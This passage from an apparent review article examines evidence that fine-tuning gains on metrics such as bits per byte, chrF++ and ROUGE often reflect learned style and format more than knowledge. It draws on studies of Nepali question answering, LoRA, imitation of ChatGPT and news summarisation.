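Lower bits per byte mean that the model gives the reference a higher probability. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 2.225 bits per byte with the Alpaca prompt to 0.779 after fine-tuning, so its geometric mean probability per character of the reference rose from about 0.21 to 0.58.

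The fine-tuned models ranked differently on bits per byte, where lower is better. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.779, clearly ahead of Qwen2.5-3B at 0.821, yet their chrF++ scores were practically equal. Gemma-2-2B, at 0.842, trailed Qwen by half that gap on bits per byte, but by 1.6 points on chrF++. Llama-3.1-8B had the best value, 0.726, but beat Llama-3.2-3B by only 0.68 chrF++ points.

Several things could have caused the mismatch, and Pant and colleagues did not test which did. When they measured bits per byte, the model was always given the correct preceding text, but when it wrote its own answer, one different word near the start could lead to a different but equally good sentence. A model can also give the reference a high probability and another wording a slightly higher one. Length is an unlikely cause, because the answers from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen were equally long on average.

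Part of the gap between Llama and Qwen may come from how they split text into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that even untrained models, which give every token the same probability, get different bits-per-byte values if their vocabularies differ. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Llama models, because they split the references identically.

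### Likelihood and understanding

A higher likelihood for the reference is not in itself evidence of understanding. Schaeffer and Koyejo explain why with multiple-choice questions, where they divide the cost in bits of the correct answer into three parts:

total cost = format + decision + rendering

The format loss is low if the model assigns a high probability to the response being one of the listed options. The decision loss is low if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the others, and the rendering loss is low if it gives the exact wording a high probability. Accuracy depends only on the decision. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these losses in 49 trained models with various tokenizers. In all 16 comparisons, format accounted for more of the difference in bits per byte than the decision did.

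In the example about Nepal's capital, a model that predicts English text gives the whole reference a low probability. Fine-tuning can raise that probability by training the model to predict Nepali in a certain spelling. Knowledge of the capital mainly affects whether the model gives "kathamadaum" a higher probability than a word such as "pokhara". Across all four models and both prompts, bits per byte fell by 64 to 66 per cent. Such a uniform fall is consistent with the models mostly learning the same language and spelling, but it doesn't prove that they did.

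*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), however, reports that as models receive more general training, the likelihood of reference solutions predicts well how often they solve maths problems. But general training improves many abilities together, whereas narrow fine-tuning can change the expected format much more than anything else. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) also shows that choosing a model by perplexity, a measure based on the same likelihood, does not always select the more accurate one. For the Nepali models, comparing the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers in the same spelling would be more informative.

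### Variation between runs and test items

A number called the seed controls the random choices in fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. Pant and colleagues trained every model with three seeds. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.19, 31.38 and 29.97, and Qwen2.5-3B scored between 29.53 and 31.42. If they had run each model only once, they could have found Qwen ahead by 1.45 points or Llama ahead by 1.85. They excluded one further Qwen run because its training became unstable, but they wrote the rule for excluding it after seeing its test scores.

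The choice of test questions adds about as much uncertainty. For a single run, the 95 per cent interval from resampling the 1,000 items was 1.7 to 2.0 chrF++ points wide, so we can't interpret differences of about one point between single runs. Rimal and Rimal had one run per model, so their half-point gap between Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B does not establish which is better.

Gemma trailed Qwen by 1.59 points. When Pant and colleagues resampled the test items, the interval for that gap was 1.14 to 2.01 points, but the interval based on seeds ran from 3.58 points behind to 0.40 ahead. The Gemma models they trained were worse on questions of this kind, but a new set of training runs might not show the same gap. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual sampling error. The gain over the untuned models is many times larger, so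 this uncertainty does not cast doubt on it.

### What human readers might add

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), a large translation project at Meta, found that human evaluators could almost always detect an improvement of one chrF++ point. This is compatible with the Nepali result because evaluators compare the outputs of two particular trained models, and a difference they can see may still be due to a lucky random seed.

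Even a larger gain does not guarantee that people will prefer the output. In a small test in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026), Bengali raters slightly preferred the original translation model, although the tuned one scored 1.98 chrF++ points higher. In Traditional Chinese, where the gain was 3.94 points, raters chose the tuned model 68 per cent of the time. Scores can also fall even when human judges prefer the tuned model's output, as happened with a Marathi fine-tune.

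Pant and colleagues did not have people assess their models' answers. Rimal and Rimal checked answers to only ten questions, which is too few to measure accuracy. Their fine-tuned models answered all ten in Romanized Nepali, and Rimal and Rimal found no errors from Qwen3-8B and two each from Llama and Mistral. A Nepali speaker who also reads English could mark a few hundred answers from before and after fine-tuning as right or wrong, regardless of language. That would show whether the models had learned to give better answers.

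## Experiments that measure style and facts separately during fine-tuning

The radiology gain combined the effect of a new format with whatever the model had learned about X-rays, and the Nepali gain combined a change of language with whatever the models had learned about answering questions. Several groups have run experiments that separate such effects. The early ones, from 2023 and 2024, mostly concern instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good responses to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers.

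Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, tuned several models using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of extra ones. They concluded that LoRA mainly taught the models how to begin a response and which stylistic words to use. Full fine-tuning changed much more, but made the answers less factual.

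### How LoRA works

A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, which are the only parts that training adjusts:

new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. If the rank r is 8, as Ghosh and colleagues set it, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers, 0.4 per cent of the number in W. The rank limits how complex the change to W can be, and α scales the size of that change.

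### Comparing the choice of each token

To find out what tuning had changed, they used a method devised by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues:

1. The tuned model writes a response, always choosing its most probable next token.
2. At each position, the untuned model receives the instruction and the tuned model's response so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
3. The researchers compare the two models' probabilities. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. They also note where the tuned model's choice ranks in the untuned model's list. A token is "unshifted" at rank 1, "marginal" at rank 2 or 3 and "shifted" below that.

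One test question asks for the longest word in English. After "pneumonoultramicroscop", the untuned model gave "ics", which continues the correct 45-letter word, a probability of 98.7 per cent and "ic" 0.87 per cent. A fully fine-tuned model gave "ics" only 32.4 per cent and "ic" 46.7 per cent, so it cut the word short. The token "ic" counts as marginal because it was the untuned model's second choice.

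The table shows the average KL divergence for two sizes of Llama 2. Each range covers training sets of 1,000 and 52,000 examples.

| Model and method | First 5% of each sentence | Remaining 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, LoRA | 0.47–0.48 | 0.13–0.18 |
| 7B, full fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.59–0.74 |
| 70B, LoRA | 0.20–0.21 | 0.07–0.09 |
| 70B, full fine-tuning | 0.72–0.74 | 0.49–0.53 |

LoRA changed the models less than full fine-tuning did, and more of the change came at the start of sentences. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However" and "typically". Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 326,000 examples did not significantly change GPT-4's quality ratings of the LoRA models' answers. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples was more factual and helpful than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000.

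Full fine-tuning also led models to reuse phrases from the training data in answers where they did not belong. One model named "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest English word, apparently because a training example used that nickname for a city with a very large basketball tournament. Four experts marked the false or irrelevant phrases in a set of responses, and about 72 per cent of those phrases appeared in the training data.

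The token comparison can understate how much knowledge a model gained from fine-tuning. The untuned model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written, so if an early word settles the answer, the two will agree on most of what follows. In the earlier X-ray sentence, the finding depends only on the word "no", so a model that had learned when to write it might differ from the untuned model only at that word.

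Ghosh and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fine-tuning in general. Their training sets taught models to converse, and a corpus chosen to teach facts or a skill might have a different effect.

### Changing only the style or only the facts

In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) measured style and facts more directly. They took 1,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and had ChatGPT rewrite each one several times, changing one thing at a time. One original describes myeloid sarcoma, a rare mass of immature cells linked to leukaemia. The casual version begins "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". Another keeps the academic style and sentence structure but changes the topic to financial fraud. A third keeps the style and the medical topic but replaces the facts with false ones.

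Zhang and Wu then calculated how probable a model found each version:

style preference = average log p(original) − average log p(casual version)

factual preference = average log p(original) − average log p(false version)

These invented numbers show how the measure works:

| Text | Log probability before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | −300 | −270 |
| Casual version | −340 | −335 |
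| False version | −330 | −304 |

The style preference rises from 40 to 65, while the factual preference rises only from 30 to 34. The original becomes 30 units more probable under the model, but the false version also becomes 26 units more probable. A developer who looked only at the loss on real abstracts would see a large improvement but could not tell how little of it was factual.

Zhang and Wu fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models on up to a million abstracts, and most of the fall in loss came from topic and style. The effect of topic and style was strongest at the start of a text, where the models learned both within 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The models learned facts slowly but steadily, and about equally at every position in the text. If the same holds for other corpora, a model fine-tuned on 9,000 examples, like the Nepali one, would learn much of the style but few facts.

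Zhang and Wu varied the models' capacity to learn by changing the LoRA rank. Models that trained only 0.02 per cent as many parameters as full fine-tuning learned topic and style about as well, but low-rank models fell well behind on facts when the training set was large. A higher learning rate, which makes each weight update larger, strengthened the preference for the training style but did not speed up the learning of facts.

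The factual preference correlated well with accuracy on medical questions, which suggests that it measures knowledge. But some of the false versions are worded so oddly that a model could detect them without medical knowledge. The false version of the sarcoma abstract mentions "inexperienced femoral cells", and a model could assign that phrase a low probability just because the wording is unusual. Zhang and Wu also concede that technical vocabulary belongs to both style and content.

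In a later test, *Beyond Perplexity* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) reduces this problem by using a language model to write pairs of true and false continuations with similar length, grammar and style. In one pair, the range of a fungus in North America extends either "north to Alaska" or "only to the southern United States". A model passes if it assigns the true continuation a higher probability. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99.56 per cent of the time when given the source paragraph, while untuned models without the paragraph were close to chance.

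With this test, Zibakhsh and colleagues found that the number of facts a model retained depended on where they placed the LoRA matrices, a difference that the ordinary loss did not reveal. However, the test measures memory of the training text. One item tests whether the model knows that a town's name comes from "Aldehulme" or "Aldenhume", which it could not work out through understanding alone. A model may also assign a higher probability to the true continuation and still write something false when it answers freely.

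### General answers from training on poems

Part of the gain from a narrow fine-tune can come from getting a base model to answer at all. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on 1,030 responses with the requests deleted, so the training data didn't show which response suited which request. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on the complete request-response pairs. The response-only model won 43.3 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4 per cent.

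The model had evidently learned a good deal about which answers fit which requests before instruction tuning. Hewitt and colleagues found that the untuned model assigned a higher probability to the correct response than to a response to some other request 80.4 per cent of the time. The instruction-tuned model did so 77.4 per cent of the time.

Even training on a single task helped models answer general requests. A model fine-tuned on 571 poems won 22.9 per cent of comparisons on such requests, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions to school maths problems won 23.7 per cent. When asked for something unlike their training data, these models mostly gave ordinary answers rather than verse or arithmetic. But a model trained on 1,000 chess games replied to almost everything with chess moves and won only 2.1 per cent.

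Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result without any training. They adjusted the untuned model's probabilities using three handwritten rules. The first made the model more likely to stop as the response grew longer, the second penalised repeated words, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. This version won 24.4 per cent of its comparisons.

These win rates are well below 50 per cent, so proper instruction tuning did help. But a base model's improvement after narrow training is weak evidence that it has learned the subject. Learning to stop after one answer, or to answer at all, could explain part of the Nepali models' gain.

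### Imitating ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest early example of style improving without knowledge. Developers were fine-tuning small open models on conversations with ChatGPT, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues did the same with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared an imitation model's answers to 255 new requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

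The researchers also measured how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on the resemblance.

| Measure | Untuned | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Single-word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
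| Correlation with length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The simple overlap score in the second row more than doubled, and about 90 per cent of that gain came from the first 20 million tokens.

The models' factual knowledge did not improve. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 per cent and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on general knowledge and programming tests did not improve either. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list and a summary, but got the facts completely wrong.

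When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered, the two models' scores on Natural Questions rose to 22 and 27. They took this as evidence that imitation works for a specific task. But format may explain part of both results, because the test accepts only an exact match with the expected answer. A model that has learned to chat could fail even when it knows the answer, and one that has learned to reply in a few words could score higher without knowing more.

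AI judges can also favour style. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that they prioritised style over factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not track separate tests of knowledge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 maths solutions. The chat model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths model 46.5 per cent, yet GPT-4o preferred the chat model's response 84.4 per cent of the time.

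### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Results like these support the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its first, general training, and that later tuning mainly teaches it which format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after turning a base model into a capable assistant with 1,000 examples. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still calls it a dominant view.

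Raghavendra and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of data and had GPT-4o sort the mistakes into types. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. Accuracy followed a power law, so each doubling of the training data multiplied it by roughly the same factor. They saw a similar trend on a newly written set of maths problems, which makes contamination an unlikely explanation. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

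*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain from adjusting only its final layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. Adjusting that layer alone reproduced most of the effect of tuning on safety and toxicity, but a gap remained on maths and truthfulness.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that knowledge need not sit in the final layer to be present already. They propose measuring how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ,

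C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or LoRA weights, all of which count toward its length in bits. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the researchers searched for short programs that work. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a trained model.

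In one of their tests, the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 scored 22.63 BLEU on translation from English to French, and a program of 3,992 bits raised this to 34.43. The program is about 500 bytes, although the prompt or examples inside it can be somewhat longer because the model helps compress them. A program that small can't contain a French vocabulary and grammar, so the model must already have known the language. A developer who fine-tuned the same model and used the lower score as the baseline could credit the training with nearly 12 BLEU points that the small program would also have produced.

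On school maths problems, a program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3's score to 72.2 per cent, whereas the untuned models in the experiment scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on its style, so the higher score means the output was better. The program's small size shows that the model needed very little new information to produce that output.

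The two sides disagree more about the hypothesis than about the data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that reaching the highest scores can take far more information. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths result, which fits the finding that reasoning keeps improving with more examples. They avoid a contradiction by letting the target score vary, but they don't set a threshold for how short a program must be to count as superficial. This makes their version of the hypothesis clearer than the original and harder to refute.

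Newer work suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can improve different things. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a small amount of fine-tuning taught a one-billion-parameter model the structure of a solution, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. Musinguzi and colleagues' chest X-ray model showed a similar pattern, with most of its clinical gain coming after ordinary fine-tuning.

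### Teaching a model new facts

Fine-tuning can add knowledge to a model. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's general training ended, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each. Its score on those questions rose from 8 to 65 out of 100, but it had trained on the same questions, so this could be recall. They also asked questions that required a second step, such as "Who is the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023?" Scores on these rose from 12 to 37. A model that had first practised multi-step questions on older facts went from 27 to 55.

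Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, ruled out prior knowledge more firmly. They took facts about small cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and replaced every name with a code so the model could not have learned the facts before. After fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on 1,938 questions and answers, they tested the same facts with new wording. The untuned model got 9.9 per cent right, which is about chance. The table shows the version of each tuned model that came closest to 95 per cent. QLoRA is LoRA with the original weights stored less precisely to save memory.

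| Method | Reworded questions correct | Unrelated abilities retained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

The models learned the facts, not just one way of stating them. Models trained at higher ranks generally learned more, but they also lost more of their other abilities, such as programming and following instructions. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on maths instead, rank made little difference to its maths scores, and its other abilities barely declined. They suggest that general training had already prepared the model for maths, whereas the map facts were entirely new.

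Ghosh and colleagues found no new knowledge in models fine-tuned at rank 8, but Zheng and colleagues taught a model hundreds of facts at the same rank. The most likely reason for the difference is the training data. The map questions taught the facts that were later tested, which general conversations seldom do.

Researchers still disagree about whether LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA learns less, while Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that it learns as much if it covers enough of the model's layers. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) supports the second view for questions about news, where LoRA matched or slightly beat full training once the rank was high enough. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization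 of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, found that standard LoRA often uses far less capacity than its rank allows, which may explain some of the weaker results. So using LoRA is not by itself a reason to dismiss a gain as style.

Learning new facts helps a model on a test only if the test covers those facts. A model fine-tuned on a company's product manuals could give better answers about those products because it has memorised their details. But a model fine-tuned on X-ray reports has to get better at reading images to diagnose new patients, because memorising earlier patients' diagnoses doesn't help.

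## News summaries with higher ROUGE that readers liked less

Fine-tuned news summarisers matched the reference summaries far more closely than a general model did, yet readers liked their summaries less. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared BRIO, then a leading fine-tuned summariser, with GPT-3, which was only instructed to summarise the article in one or three sentences.

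One version of BRIO was trained on CNN/DailyMail, which uses the bullet points published alongside each article as its reference summary. The other was trained on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The comparison also included T0, an instruction-following model trained on many tasks, with data that included both of these datasets.

### What readers chose

GPT-3 might have trained on older articles, so Goyal and colleagues collected 100 new ones from CNN and 100 from the BBC, all published between March and June 2022. They recruited 60 US residents for the CNN articles and 60 UK residents for the BBC ones. Each person read five articles and, for each one, picked the best and worst of the models' summaries, with ties allowed. Three people judged the summaries of each article. The researchers asked them which summary they would want to see while browsing the web, without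 defining what makes a summary good.

The table shows the percentage of articles for which a majority picked each model as best or worst. The ROUGE-L scores, out of 100, come from other, older articles, 500 from each collection's test set.

| Articles | Model | ROUGE-L | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO | 31.4 | 36% | 24% |
| CNN | T0 | 28.5 | 8% | 67% |
| CNN | GPT-3 | 24.7 | 58% | 9% |
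| BBC | BRIO | 41.0 | 20% | 56% |
| BBC | T0 | 35.8 | 30% | 29% |
| BBC | GPT-3 | 20.6 | 57% | 15% |

On the BBC articles, readers ranked the systems in exactly the reverse order of their ROUGE-L scores. Goyal and colleagues put GPT-3's average deficit at 7 ROUGE-L points, which is about right for CNN but too low overall. BRIO led GPT-3 by 6.7 points on CNN, 11.1 on the Daily Mail and 20.4 on the BBC. Researchers had generally treated a lead of 5 points or more as a reliable sign of better summaries. GPT-3 scored even lower than earlier work had reported for copying an article's first three sentences.

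The paper's claim that people "overwhelmingly" preferred GPT-3 is too strong. All three readers agreed that GPT-3's summary was best for fewer than 30 per cent of the articles, and BRIO got at least one vote for best on more than 60 per cent of the CNN articles.

### Habits learned from the references

CNN's bullet points mostly reuse the article's words, often from near the top, and BRIO had learned to do the same. Its summary of an article on mortgage rates included the exact rate and date from the opening lines. GPT-3's summary left out those figures but included a point from later in the article, that the central bank was raising interest rates.

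The XSum references use much more new wording than the CNN references, and the BRIO version trained on them also used more. In its BBC summaries, 61 per cent of the bigrams did not appear in the article, compared with 36 per cent in the CNN version's summaries. GPT-3's share was nearly the same for both, at 42 per cent for the BBC and 41 per cent for CNN.

In XSum, each reference summary is the article's first sentence, which was automatically removed from the text given to the model. The model therefore had to learn to write the first sentence from the rest of the article. Suppose an article begins "A man has died in a house fire in Leeds", and the remaining text never names the city. The reference still contains "Leeds", so training rewards the model for guessing a likely city.

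BRIO was trained on articles with the first sentence removed, but anyone using a summariser would give it the whole article. When Goyal and colleagues did this, about 30 per cent of the outputs were very poor. One read only "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers replaced each bad output with a better candidate from the same model if they could find one. Otherwise they removed the article's first sentence and tried again, which often produced a summary with false details. Readers who picked BRIO as the worst often mentioned misleading or incorrect information, even though the researchers had already discarded its most obvious failures.

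T0's scores are the clearest sign that training on a collection's references raises ROUGE. T0 beat GPT-3 by 15 ROUGE-L points on XSum and by 4 to 6 on CNN and the Daily Mail, all of which it had trained on. On Newsroom, which it had not trained on, T0 scored 21.4 and GPT-3 scored 22.2. PEGASUS, another summariser, had been fine-tuned on Newsroom and scored 35.7.

BRIO's advantage came partly from wording and partly from having learned which facts the reference bullet points tend to include. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split CNN/DailyMail references into single facts and had annotators look for each one in the models' summaries. BRIO's summaries contained 43 per cent of the facts, and GPT-3's 27 per cent.

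BRIO had become better at predicting reference summaries that annotators did not much like, although choosing the same facts as a news editor could count as a real skill. When the annotators rated how well each summary covered the important information in the article, the references came last with 2.94 out of 5, behind BRIO with 3.49 and GPT-3 with 3.76.

### What better references changed

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate the references alongside the models' summaries. Faithfulness is the share of summaries the annotators judged to be supported by the article, and the other ratings are out of 5.

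| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | XSum faithfulness | XSum coherence | XSum relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.84 | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 0.58 | 4.68 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 0.99 | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GPT-3, five examples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The 0.37 means that many summaries in the training pairs go beyond the text the model has to summarise. It doesn't mean that BBC journalists got most of their facts wrong. The annotators apparently saw the shortened articles, so a true detail from the missing first sentence would count as unsupported.

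The last two rows compare the same GPT-3 model with and without five XSum references in its prompt. The references made its summaries more coherent but much less faithful. This is prompting, not fine-tuning, but it shows that a model can learn to write unfaithful summaries from the references.

Zhang and colleagues then paid six freelance writers to produce new summaries of about 50 words, as if for a newsletter. Three writers summarised each of 50 articles from each collection, and they worked from complete BBC articles. Annotators checked 100 of these summaries and rated 93 per cent as faithful, compared with an average of 64 per cent for the original references.

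With the original XSum references, models with higher ROUGE-L tended to be slightly less faithful (rank correlation −0.27). The correlation became clearly positive when the freelancers' summaries served as references instead. Translation researchers had similarly found that better references improve their metrics. The sample was small, and Zhang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the new summaries. They concluded that low-quality training data could account for the fine-tuned models' poor results, and left open which approach would perform better with better data.

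*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared versions of BART, a small model with about 350 million parameters, that were trained on different reference summaries. Judges compared each version's summaries of 50 articles with GPT-3.5's. The version trained on the original CNN/DailyMail references won or tied on 2 articles, compared with 18 for the version trained on about 10,000 GPT-3.5 summaries and then a smaller number of GPT-4 summaries.

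The researchers judged the summaries themselves and agreed with one another only 55 per cent of the time. The second version also wrote longer summaries, averaging 92 words against 79. Still, the difference in the judges' preferences is large, and it suggests that the original references were limiting the quality of BART's summaries.

Even with better references, ROUGE could not replace readers' judgments. The same researchers trained another version of BART to give higher probabilities to summaries that GPT-4 ranked higher. Its ROUGE-1 score, which measures single-word overlap, was 58.7 against GPT-4's own summaries, compared with 63.2 for the version trained only to copy GPT-4. But when the judges compared the two versions directly, they rated the new version's summary as good or better for 39 of the 50 articles, and the copying version's as good or better for 17.

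ROUGE can still help compare models that have had similar exposure to the references. On CNN/DailyMail, Zhang and colleagues found that ROUGE-L unduly favoured fine-tuned models over prompted ones. But when one prompted model led another by more than 5 points, people usually rated the higher-scoring model better.

### How much the comparison can show

Readers can prefer a less accurate summary, but this is not a serious worry for the BBC articles, because Zhang and colleagues' annotators also judged GPT-3 far more faithful than BRIO. On CNN/DailyMail, both models were nearly always faithful, so GPT-3's advantage with readers probably had more to do with style and choice of content.

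Some of GPT-3's advantage over BRIO may have had little to do with the articles. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, annotators also rated summaries without seeing the article, scoring GPT-3 at 3.72 and BRIO at 3.51. Seeing the article widened the gap only slightly. Across 12 fine-tuned models, the average rating from annotators who had read the article correlated at 0.875 with average summary length, so people may simply have liked longer summaries.

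Length is unlikely to explain the whole preference for GPT-3. In that study, BART's and GPT-3's summaries had the same average length, yet annotators who had read the article rated GPT-3's higher, at 3.76 against 3.52. In Goyal and colleagues' test, GPT-3's CNN summaries were about nine words longer than BRIO's, but the difference in length correlated only weakly (0.17) with the difference in votes. For the BBC articles, which were used to compare GPT-3 with T0, the correlation was 0.02.

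The most important limit is that BRIO is a fine-tuned BART, not a fine-tuned GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, several hundred times as many as BART, and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions. That training may have included people's preferences between summaries, in which case it was close to training for the reader test. Goyal and colleagues' results therefore can't show that fine-tuning made any model worse, but they do show that the summaries readers like least can lead by 20 ROUGE-L points when only one of the models was trained on the references.

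Goyal and colleagues thought that fine-tuning might still beat prompting if developers had a large set of summaries worth imitating, and that readers in specialised fields might prefer models tuned for those fields.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work only partly shows whether the divergence persists, because it seldom reports both overlap scores and readers' choices for the same summarisers. Fine-tuned models can no longer be assumed to have higher overlap scores. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025), prompted models nearly matched older fine-tuned ones on most automatic scores. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on hospital summaries raised Mistral-7B's ROUGE-1 by only 0.74 per cent and slightly lowered Llama's.

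A fine-tuned model can also lose its ROUGE lead when the references come from another publisher. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) tested a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail on 6,370 BBC articles. Its ROUGE-L was 0.139, while the prompted models scored between 0.171 and 0.188. Length may explain part of this gap, since the prompts asked for one or two sentences and BART takes no such instruction. Despite its lower ROUGE-L, BART did best in one of two checks of whether the summaries agreed with the articles, and the references did worst.

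*BriefMe* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning, which the GPT-3 study does not, though it uses an AI judge instead of readers. The models were fine-tuned to write section headings for US Supreme Court briefs, with the lawyers' own headings as references. The judge scored headings from 1 to 5 according to guides on legal writing. Mistral-7B's score fell from 4.0 with an instruction alone to 3.8 after fine-tuning, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 4.1 to 3.7, although some automatic measures suggested that fine-tuning had helped.

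The lawyers' headings averaged only about 3.5 before the researchers removed the weak ones, so the models may have learned some of the headings' faults. But AI judges can favour the style of AI-written text, and the drop was small, about 6 per cent on average.

Some human references are better than model summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human references from five other collections with summaries by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People ranked the human summary higher in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent. The researchers argue that asking only for an overall preference can reward fluency over content, which may have happened in the earlier news studies. They did not test a fine-tuned summariser, but training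 one to resemble these references would be more promising than training it to resemble CNN's bullet points.

In the related task of rewriting sentences in simpler language, *Simplify-This* (2026) found that fine-tuning could both raise overlap scores and produce output that readers preferred. People chose the fine-tuned models' output 46.9 per cent of the time and the prompted output 31.5 per cent, with the rest ties. Fine-tuning also raised BART-base's SARI, which compares the words a system adds, deletes and keeps with the references, from 26.9 to 36.1. The prompted version had returned 70 per cent of the sentences unchanged, so here fine-tuning taught the model to attempt the task.

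## Long answers on Reddit, where off-topic text scores well

BRIO's news summaries had higher ROUGE scores than GPT-3's, although readers preferred GPT-3's. On long answers to open questions, a fine-tuned system's answers have scored higher than human answers that readers strongly preferred. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer built that system, took first place in a public ranking with it, and then tested what its score meant (*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, 2021).

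The questions come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations of complicated things. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) made the *ELI5* dataset from about 272,000 of its threads. The answers average 130 words.

Fan and colleagues' own results gave some reason to doubt ROUGE. When asked how jellyfish function without brains, one of their models wrote sentences such as "They can not move. They move." That model averaged 20.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while a model that copied readable sentences from web pages averaged 17.5. They still found ROUGE useful for ranking related models, but people preferred the human answer to their best model's answer 86 per cent of the time.

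### Random documents in place of relevant ones

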